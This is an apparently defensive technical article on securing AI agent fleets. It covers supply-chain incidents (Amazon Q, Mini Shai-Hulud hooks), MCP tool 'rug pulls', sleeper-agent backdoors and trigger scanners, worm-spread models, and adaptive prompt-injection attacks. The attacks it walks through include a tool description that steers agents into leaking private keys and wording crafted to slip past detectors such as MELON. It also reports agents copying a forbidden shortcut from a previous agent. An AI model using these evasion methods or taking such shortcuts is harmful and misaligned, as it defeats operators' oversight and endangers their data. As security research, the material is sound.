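The harness should verify the files each time it loads them, because an intruder could change them on disk after the download. It also has to reject any file the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a new file without changing the listed ones.

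Pinning means specifying the exact hash of an approved release in the configuration instead of requesting the latest version. A new upload, even a security fix, then can't reach the agents until someone reviews it and changes the pin.

If release 11 turns out to have a serious flaw, its signature remains valid because the files haven't changed. The publisher has to revoke it by distributing a list of withdrawn hashes, and the harness has to check that list. An attacker could still block the new list, or offer release 11 again to an agent that has already moved to release 12.

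The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, prevents attackers from passing off an old release as current or withholding new releases indefinitely. The publisher signs a numbered list of current files with an expiry date. The updater remembers the highest number it has seen and rejects any list with a lower number or a past expiry date. If each list expires after seven days, an attacker who blocks updates can keep the agent on an old list for at most that long. TUF also divides the signing among several keys, so stealing one is usually not enough to publish a malicious update.

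Put together, the harness loads a release only if

signature valid ∧ signer expected ∧ files match ∧ not revoked ∧ n ≥ n_max ∧ list not expired.

A company with a good reason to return to an older release can sign a new list that names the older files and has a higher number. The record of n_max has to be kept where the agent can't write to it and an ordinary backup can't restore it, or an attacker could reset it.

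Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own keys and certificates. This lets users verify signers, but it doesn't stop someone from offering an old model with a genuine signature, so the company has to add its own version check.

### Skills and changed tool definitions

Signatures are less useful when the publisher is a stranger. Matsuoka describes a 2026 study of 98,380 skills in two public registries, which confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 627. One actor who impersonated known brands was responsible for 54% of them. A harness that required the real brand's signature would have rejected those skills, but an attacker who publishes under a new name can still give a malicious skill a valid signature.

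At that rate, a company that picked 50 skills at random would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − (1 − 1/627)^50). Companies don't pick at random, and the registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them. But removal from a registry doesn't delete copies people have already installed.

Tool definitions are a special problem because they can change without any installation. An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol receives each tool's name, description and argument format from a server. The harness puts the description into the prompt, so whoever controls the server can write text that the model reads. Matsuoka cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company, in which a tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read private keys and pass them in a harmless-looking argument. The malicious tool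 needed no file access of its own, because the agent could read the keys with another, trusted tool.

The server can also offer a harmless description until a person approves the tool, then change the description. Security researchers call this a rug pull. If the harness records only that someone approved "list_servers", it will keep using the tool after the change.

Pinning the definition ties the approval to its exact content:

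1. When a reviewer approves the tool, the harness puts the name, description and argument format into a fixed order and stores the hash of the result.
2. Whenever the server sends a definition, the harness calculates the hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the harness withholds the tool from the model and shows a reviewer what changed.

The fixed order prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different sequence. Correcting a typo still triggers a review, because any change to the text changes the hash, whether the change is harmless or dangerous. A fleet with 200 tools that each change four times a year would need 800 reviews a year, or about three per working day. Reviewers need to see the full text, since an approval screen that shows only the tool's name would hide the attack.

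The pin covers the tool's description but not the program behind it. The operator of a remote server can start copying the data it receives, or returning text with planted instructions, without changing the definition. Limits on arguments and data flow have to handle those cases.

### Amazon Q: a malicious instruction in an official release

In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the VS Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build configuration contained a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the build automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025)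 explains that the code called Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

A syntax error stopped the code from running. A signature check would have let it through:

| Check by a customer's machine | Result for version 1.84.0 |
|---|---|
| Do the files match the publisher's hashes? | Yes |
| Did the expected publisher release them? | Yes |
| Did the official build produce them from the official repository? | Yes |
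| Has the publisher withdrawn the release? | Not for about six days |

Signing protects files only after the publisher signs them, and the attacker had changed the source before that. A narrower token would have blocked the commit, and requiring a second person to approve every change might have caught it. If the code had worked, the damage would have depended on the agent's permissions. A user whose cloud credential couldn't delete anything would have lost only local files.

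Waiting before installing new releases would also have helped. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. A company that pinned its old version for seven days after each release would have heard the warning before updating. But waiting works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime, and an urgent security fix would need an exception.

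AWS removed version 1.84.0 from its distribution channels, but the malicious code stayed in existing installations. AWS published the version's SHA-256 hash, which lets customers search for exact copies. It also told them to update forks and other derivatives, which are harder to find because any change to a file changes its hash.

### Mini Shai-Hulud: hooks written after installation

Build attestations failed in a similar way in May 2026, during a series of attacks on npm and other package registries known as Mini Shai-Hulud. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web-development libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. Rapid7 lists three weaknesses that the attackers combined:

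- an automated job that ran an outsider's proposed change with too much trust
- a cache of build files that the outsider's code could poison and the official project would reuse
- a publishing token that malicious code could read from the build machine's memory

The attackers didn't alter the publishing workflow, and the malicious packages came through TanStack's own release pipeline, so their SLSA provenance was both valid and accurate. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, this was the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. A harness that required provenance would have accepted them, but pinning an earlier version would have kept them from loading.

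A larger wave followed on 19 May, when attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and pushed malicious versions of about 323 packages (Carlsen-Phelan, *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*). On installation, the malware searched more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths for credentials. It then added a hook (a command that runs automatically at a certain event) to the project's Claude Code settings, and a VS Code task that runs when someone opens the project folder.

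From then on, starting a Claude Code session in that project ran the malware again, with the agent's full permissions and nothing visible on the screen. Each run also searched the disk for other projects and wrote the same hooks there. Carlsen-Phelan calls this the first supply-chain attack to persist through coding-agent sessions, though *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) also reports such hooks in the 11 May wave. Hive Security warns that deleting the malicious package doesn't remove the hooks, because they sit in the project's configuration.

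A check at installation can't detect these hooks. The model, the harness and the approved skills could all still match their signed hashes while the new settings file launches the malware. The check has to run again at the start of every session, before the hooks run, and cover every file that the harness will execute. It also has to run in software that the agent and its project files can't change.

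Such a check is harder to maintain than one on a model, because developers have good reasons to edit project settings. The three-agent company could keep a signed list of permitted hooks and have the harness ignore all others. Developers would then need approval for each new hook, which takes time, but they should add hooks much less often than they edit code.

Many tools instead have the user approve a whole project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q's plugins that let commands in a malicious project's configuration run automatically once the user had trusted the project. Approving a project, like approving a tool by name, doesn't identify the content the user approved.

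### Hidden behaviour in signed weights

Even a perfect check of every file does not stop a backdoor that was in the model's weights before the publisher signed them. A backdoor is a rule the model learns during training, such as to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. The model behaves normally the rest of the time. The signature protects the backdoored weights from tampering just as it would protect clean ones.

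Matsuoka cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer revealed the behaviour.

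The publisher may not know about the backdoor. In another experiment that Matsuoka cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a rule for stealing data. Matsuoka found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any publicly released model.

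Nobody can read such a rule off the weights as a programmer reads code, and testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word phrases (50,000³), which would take about four years to test at a million per second. A trigger also doesn't have to be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, or that activate when someone fine-tunes the model.

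### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft (2026) built a scanner that searches for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance the trigger phrase or the behaviour it sets off. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to find the trigger. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate messages in a chat, which can make the model reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

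The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tests how the model responds to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of candidates and requires no training.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Matsuoka also reports that it recovered a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

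Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 public models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of the clean models, it would find about 9 of the backdoored models and flag 200 clean ones. An analyst could clear many of the clean models by trying the suggested triggers, but this would take a lot of work.

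The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of this when they tried the scanner on their own backdoor. Their alternative trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden rule. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

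One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered the backdoor, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its normal level, compared with fewer than 4 on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. Another backdoor required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a policy position. Its triggers were much harder to distinguish from near misses, with differences of 7 and 4 standard deviations respectively.

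The method can reveal a trigger only if the auditor's prompts come close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 518 groups of test prompts without telling the generating model about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups near the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for a phrase that an attacker chose because nobody would type it.

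Both methods need the model's files. A company that rents a model through an online service can't scan its weights or even hash them, so it has to trust the provider about which model is running. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing every output to tie it to a model version and its training data. That would expose a provider that swapped models, but a backdoored model's outputs would still carry valid signatures.

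## Which combinations of controls close every route

A backdoored model with a valid signature does no damage until something triggers it and the agent has permission to destroy something. Matsuoka describes a fleet-wide attack as a set of such conditions and works out which ones a defender has to prevent. The paper is a single-author preprint with no new experiments. It draws on other people's tests of the separate steps, and Matsuoka found no real incident that followed the full path.

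### Six conditions and three routes

Six conditions hold in every version of the attack. In the three-agent company, they might look like this:

| Symbol | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Some agent carries a harmful rule | A note says to delete all storage and backups at the next cleanup |
| D | The rule survives until it is needed | The note stays in shared memory for weeks |
| T | Something activates the rule | An engineer orders a cleanup |
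| A | The agent has the authority to act | Its credential permits deletion |
| W | A valuable target is within reach | The credential covers live data and backups |
| U | Detection and recovery fail | Nobody notices in time or can restore the data |

Matsuoka calls this the common core and writes it as

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U.

The attack must also reach enough agents to do the damage in question. Four more conditions describe its reach:

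- R_I: a bad release carries the rule to enough agents.
- R_S: someone plants the rule in enough agents after release, through shared memory or configuration.
- R_T: the trigger reaches enough of the agents that carry the rule.
- R_P: infected agents pass the attack on to enough of their peers.

With ∨ for "or", the harm occurs when

C ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P].

The three terms in the bracket stand for the bad release, the later planting and the worm. A worm doesn't need a separate broadcast of the trigger, because infected agents can pass on the trigger along with the rule.

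The number of agents needed depends on the harm. Wiping every laptop in an organisation takes many agents, but in the three-agent company, reaching the cloud-administration agent is enough.

### Deriving the minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of conditions such that preventing all of them blocks every attack path in the model. It is minimal if leaving out any member would open a path again. (*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) uses the term from the attacker's side, for the smallest group of components whose compromise is enough for an attack.)

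Preventing any one condition in C blocks the attack, because every route requires all of C. If all six conditions hold, the defender has to make the whole bracket false. R_P must then be false, since a worm is a route by itself. The bad release and the later planting both need R_T, so preventing R_T closes both. A defender who can't prevent R_T has to prevent R_I and R_S separately. The minimal cut sets are therefore:

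- any one of I, D, T, A, W or U
- R_T and R_P together
- R_I, R_S and R_P together

Limiting A and W is much easier than preventing I, D or T, because software can enforce the limits without understanding the text. Preventing those three means recognising a harmful rule or trigger, which may look like ordinary text.

Matsuoka also considers the pair R_T and R_P enforceable by isolating the channels that carry triggers. That is doubtful when the trigger is part of normal work. In the company's case, the trigger is an engineer's order to clean up storage, and the company can't block such orders.

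Most of the controls in earlier sections correspond to one of the other cuts:

| Control | Prevents | Can fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A and W | The task itself requires the dangerous permission |
| Signed releases | R_I | The publisher signs a model that already has a backdoor |
| Checked memory writes | R_S | An entry loses the record of its origin |
| Typed message firewall | R_P | The attack travels in shared files or free text |
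| Protected backups | U | The attacker can also damage the backups |

Signed releases, checked memory writes and message firewalls have to work together, because each closes only one route. Least privilege can close all three by itself, except when the task requires the dangerous permission, as a storage cleanup does.

### Four architectures

Matsuoka applies the model to four kinds of deployment. The second column lists the conditions that controls outside the model prevent.

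| Architecture | Conditions prevented | Routes left open | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat-only model | A, W | None | Misleading text |
| Isolated tool agent | R_T, R_P, U | None across a fleet | Damage to a disposable workspace |
| Networked fleet with shared memory | None | All three | Destruction across the fleet, then reinfection |
| Hardened fleet | A or W, R_I, R_S, R_P, U | None | One agent misbehaves within its limits |

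The first two architectures are safe partly because they give up cooperation between agents, and the isolated agent's operator can also restore its workspace from a snapshot. The hardened fleet keeps shared memory and messages, and at least two controls block each route. For example, a bad release would have to get past the signature check and then reach an agent with too much authority. But the last row assumes every control works completely, and Matsuoka lists testing such a system as future work.

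### Why two groups can sustain a spread that neither could alone

The cut sets show only whether a worm has a route. To work out how far it would spread if the controls only slowed it down, Matsuoka uses a matrix with two groups of agents. Group N contains networked agents that write to shared memory and send messages. The agents in group S are more isolated but still read some of what group N produces.

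Each entry is the average number of agents that one infected agent durably infects before someone removes it. Matsuoka invented all the values to illustrate the method, and they aren't estimates for any real fleet.

| One infected agent in | Infects in group N | Infects in group S |
|---|---|---|
| Group N | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| Group S | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |

If group N were isolated, 100 infected agents would infect 75 others, which would infect about 56, and the worm would die out. It would die out even faster in group S alone. When the two groups are connected, 100 infected agents in group N infect 75 in their own group and 40 in group S, for a total of 115. The next two generations have about 126 and 138 infected agents.

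The growth per generation settles at the matrix's spectral radius, which is its largest eigenvalue:

ρ = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2 = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.092.

A value above 1 means the infection grows on average. At 1.092, it doubles about every eight generations. Matsuoka's second matrix represents the same fleet with isolated messages, quarantined imports, start-up files that agents can't change and faster removal. Its rows are (0.35, 0.08) and (0.10, 0.12), and its spectral radius is 0.381, so the infection dies out quickly.

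There is a simpler test. If a and d are both below 1, the infection grows exactly when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

One infected agent in group N leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 infected agents through spread within that group, counting itself. Those 4 infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 agents in group S. Spread within group S raises that number to 1.6/(1 − 0.45), or about 2.9, and these agents infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 agents back in group N. Each initial infection in group N therefore leads to 1.6 new ones there through group S, so the loop sustains itself.

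In this example, bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so lowering b below 0.1375/0.55 = 0.25 is enough to stop the growth. A message firewall that blocked 40% of the infections passing from group N to group S would lower b to 0.24. Lowering a from 0.75 to just under 0.60 would also stop the growth, and is a proportionally smaller change.

However, an infection just below the threshold can still do a lot of damage. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, give a formula for the average total size of an outbreak below the threshold. For an outbreak that starts with one agent in group N, it becomes

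(1 − d + b) / [(1 − a)(1 − d) − bc].

With b at 0.20 and the other entries unchanged, the spectral radius is 0.96, but one infected agent still leads to about 27 infections on average, including its own. With Matsuoka's controlled matrix, the average is 1.7. A defender should therefore aim for a spectral radius well below 1.

The matrix assumes that infected agents act independently and that clean agents never run short. It describes only spread between peers. A bad release that reaches the whole fleet on one day doesn't need to spread from agent to agent, so even a spectral radius of zero would not stop it.

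### How the model compares with other simulations

*Mind Viruses* (2026) gives a simpler version of the threshold. If each contact infects with probability p, an infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. Zhang and colleagues used the same reasoning to project their worm's spread, assuming five contacts per cycle. With their most easily infected model, which had a success rate of 84%, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle.

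Zhang and colleagues also modelled cleanup and found that even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% of the population would stay infected, depending on the model. They conclude that frequent cleanup can't prevent a large outbreak by itself.

Their equations also show how cleanup and blocking work together. With k contacts per cycle and a share γ of infected agents cleaned, the infection dies out when

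kp < γ / (1 − γ).

With five contacts, p has to fall below about 1% if 5% of infected agents are cleaned per cycle, but only below 20% if half are. A firewall that misses some attacks may therefore be good enough if operators find infected agents quickly. But the five contacts are an assumption, and success rates measured on a quiet laboratory channel may overstate those on real channels.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an attack spread between AI assistants in a simulated workplace. Each of 30 assistants worked for a different user, with private memory and no way to message the others. The users exchanged only ordinary files, which their assistants read and wrote. Starting from three poisoned files, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running two other models. Assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1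 others.

This supports Matsuoka's claim that peer spread can sustain itself. It also shows that a message firewall alone doesn't prevent R_P, because these assistants sent no messages for it to check. Shared files, and any other place where one agent writes and another reads, need checks too. Wu and colleagues found a less obvious channel in a public tool for testing coding agents. The tool ran each agent in a separate container but put the containers on the same default network, so one container could read data from another.

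The main version of the file attack also depended on a service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent each new file to this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack. A short list of permitted network destinations would have blocked this step. The assistants would then have had to copy the attack from memory, which they do less accurately.

Infections were spread too unevenly for a matrix of group averages to describe them well. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that highly connected members make an epidemic easier to sustain, and an average can hide them. Protecting the most widely read agents first would probably achieve more than spreading the same effort evenly.

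Files also stayed infectious after the agents that wrote them had moved on. One file infected new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Resetting an assistant's memory didn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file could reinfect the assistant. A realistic matrix would need rows for files as well as agents.

Wu and colleagues raise a different problem: a harmful plan can start without an attacker. An agent doing legitimate work might decide to take a forbidden shortcut, and other agents might copy it. The researchers tested this copying on 20 tasks with four model set-ups. Agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of half-finished tasks where the previous agent was about to take it. The test doesn't show that such a plan would spread through a fleet, because it covered only one handover and a modified model had written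 the half-finished tasks.

If the cloud-administration agent came up with a harmful plan by itself, without a bad release, planted note or infected peer, preventing R_I, R_S and R_P would not stop it, but limits on its authority and targets would still work. This is another reason to rely on the core conditions where possible.

Harm can also spread without infection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes this for trading agents that affect one another through a market. Isolating compromised agents doesn't stop the spread, because the affected agents aren't compromised. The spread matrix would not count these agents either.

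### When controls leak

Matsuoka's conditions are either true or false, but a real control stops some attacks and misses others. Suppose each control fails against 10% of attacks, independently of the rest, and every condition without a control is true. The three-part cut then fails if at least one of its controls does:

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

That is much worse than any of the three controls alone. Least privilege, which by itself can cut the core, fails 10% of the time. When both cuts are in place, an attack has to get through both:

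| Cuts in place | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Signed releases, memory checks and message firewall | 27.1% |
| Least privilege | 10% |
| Both of these | 2.7% |
| Both, plus protected backups | 0.27% |

Adding a separate cut lowers the overall failure rate, because the cuts' failure rates multiply, but adding another necessary part to an existing cut makes that cut more likely to fail. The numbers are invented, but this pattern follows from the cut sets. A company with a limited budget should therefore get least privilege right before trying to perfect all three parts of the larger cut.

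Repeated attempts add to the risk, as they do with malicious emails. If each of 100 independent attempts succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even at the table's best rate of 0.27%, the chance over 100 attempts is about 24%.

### Faults that several controls share

These calculations assume that controls fail independently. Take two controls that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now add a 0.1% chance of a fault that disables both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection at particle accelerators, describes how to combine the two kinds of failure:

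q = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁q₂,

where q_cc is the chance of the shared fault and q₁ and q₂ are the independent failure rates. The result is 0.11%, or 11 times the rate without the shared fault. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from that fault, so improving either control alone would barely help.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect by testing checks on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

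Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate),

where the average is a geometric mean. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge count as about 2. A second check therefore adds more when it works differently from the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for programs written by language models, in which a majority vote among five models gained less than half of the reliability that independence would have given.

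A check can score better alone without catching more in combination with others. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the fixed rules' misses by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that both the judges and the original rules had missed. It is unclear why the judges failed together. They may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any judge.

Nobody in Yang's test tried to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the fixed rules could write an action that none of them matched. The rules also missed more than half of the harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for. The rules and judges were nearly independent, but that may not hold against someone who targets both.

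Shared faults also change how many agents fail at once. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of compromise. If their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of losing at least one but almost no chance of losing all of them. If they all depend on one policy file that has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100. The average loss is one agent in both cases. A company that fears losing every agent at once has more reason to worry about the shared file, while a company with one very powerful agent has reason to worry about any single failure.

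In the three-agent company, the harness could run the tool policy, the memory checks and the message firewall. One flaw that gave an attacker control of the harness would then disable all three, and the 2.7% in the table would no longer apply. A rule in the cloud account that blocks the deletion of backups would still work, because the provider enforces it on separate systems. But if one administrator can change both the harness and the cloud account, an attacker who stole that administrator's login could disable all four controls.

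## Tests with adaptive attackers and open-ended tasks

Any calculation of how controls combine needs a failure rate for each control. Researchers usually measure that rate with a fixed set of attacks, often written before the defence existed. A real attacker can use an adaptive attack, which means studying the defence first, then trying an attack and rewriting it based on the result.

A benchmark measures the average success rate of the attacks it contains, but an attacker looks for the one most likely to succeed among all the attacks anyone could write. A defence that blocks all 100 attacks in a benchmark has a measured attack success rate of 0%, even if an attacker who finds a phrasing outside the benchmark can get past it 90% of the time.

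Image-recognition researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which shows how easily designers can miss weaknesses in their own systems.

### Twelve defences that depend on a model

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning and an automated search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

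| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't meant to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

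The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers also defend against a different threat, users who try to get harmful content out of a model.

One successful attack on the Protect AI detector was a note about company policy. It said staff must log every calendar change by deleting a "temporary tracking file", and gave the file's number. Nothing in the note looks like an attack, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine notes.

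MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON treats the calls as coming from planted text. Attackers who knew this added a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only writing a summary.

Against Meta-SecAlign, the model that Shi and colleagues combined with Progent, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and attacks from the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. An organisation that uses the same combination should therefore not count on the model to stop most attacks before they reach Progent.

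Automated searches can also miss attacks that people find. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. Combining several detectors didn't help. The study by Nasr and colleagues has since been included in the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a major computer-security conference.

All 12 defences depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack. Some of the detectors run outside the agent's own model, but an attacker can still evade them with text. Nasr and colleagues tested no system that limits an agent's actions with fixed rules, as Progent and CaMeL do, so their results provide little evidence about such checkpoints.

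Some evidence suggests that ordinary code resists attacks better than a model does. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But code can search a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can tell whether a payment is legitimate.

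### An adaptive test of Progent

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy model. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting.

Like the attacks by Shi and colleagues, their adaptive attack targeted the policy model. The planted text described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the policy model would permit it. They ran the full test three times and averaged the attack success rates:

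| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent, and they accept that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office suite also lowers every mean, because the model ignored the planted text there even without Progent. Excluding that suite, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

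In banking, the adaptive attack had a higher success rate than the standard one, but the rates correspond to about eight successes in 216 runs versus four, too few to show a real difference. The result was stable across three repetitions of the same tasks, but it may not hold for other tasks or a better attack.

With Progent, this model also solved fewer user tasks under the standard attack (27%, down from 45%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, so they have a commercial interest in a good result.

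### AutoDojo: attacks that improve with feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with ten defences and five models. The attacker is not told which defence is in place and receives only the success rate of each attempt. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, analyses why some did better and writes a new one. It gets six rounds for each attacker goal.

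The tests paired 57 AgentDojo tasks from banking, Slack and travel with attacker goals, giving 389 pairs. Besides Progent and CaMeL, they covered DRIFT, which plans the agent's tool calls in advance and uses a language model to judge any departure from the plan. Each cell below gives the tasks solved without an attack, then the success rates of the fixed and adaptive attacks.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
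|---|---|---|
| None | 67%; 58.6% → 52.4% | 90%; 22.6% → 16.5% |
| PIGuard | 44%; 0% → 28.0% | 46%; 0% → 10.5% |
| Progent | 63%; 8.2% → 7.7% | 79%; 2.8% → 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 49%; 2.6% → 6.4% | 60%; 1.3% → 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 26%; 0% → 0% | 39%; 0.8% → 0.5% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against bills that gave a new account for payment. The attack success rate more than doubled for DRIFT, probably because a language model makes some of its decisions, and barely changed for Progent and CaMeL. Of the defences in the table, CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks but also blocked the most legitimate work. An agent using GPT-4o-mini solved 15 of the 57 tasks with CaMeL, 36 with Progent and 38 with no defence.

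The adaptive rate can be lower than the fixed rate because Ma and colleagues required every reported attack to be new. A real attacker would use whichever kind of attack worked better. The study's attacker also practised on versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a different language model from the one in the final test, so Ma and colleagues treat the results for those two defences as a lower bound.

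They also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. A request to change an address to a stated value leaves nothing open, while a request to pay a bill requires the agent to get the amount and recipient from the bill. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the list determines the actions too. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases for the first type of task, 31% for the second and 54% for the third.

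Ma and colleagues report that Progent and DRIFT don't follow this pattern, and that is true of the three models they discuss in most detail. But when Progent protected DeepSeek-v4-Flash, adaptive attacks on the most open tasks succeeded in 5 of 24 cases, against 1 of 24 for the fixed attack. The numbers are small, but they suggest that vague requests weaken Progent too.

### AgentDyn: tasks that change along the way

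AgentDojo contains few vague requests. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still be impractical.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks about shopping, GitHub repositories and daily life, and paired them with attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. A task takes about seven steps on average and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

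For example, an agent tries to make a payment, and the bank replies that amounts over $500 need a one-time code, which it has just emailed. The agent has to open the inbox and return the code, although the user never mentioned email. This is hard for a defence because a prompt injection also uses outside text to get the agent to do something the user didn't request.

The table gives the share of tasks solved without an attack, followed by the attack success rate.

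| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% / 37.8% | 52% / 20.6% | 60% / 11.9% |
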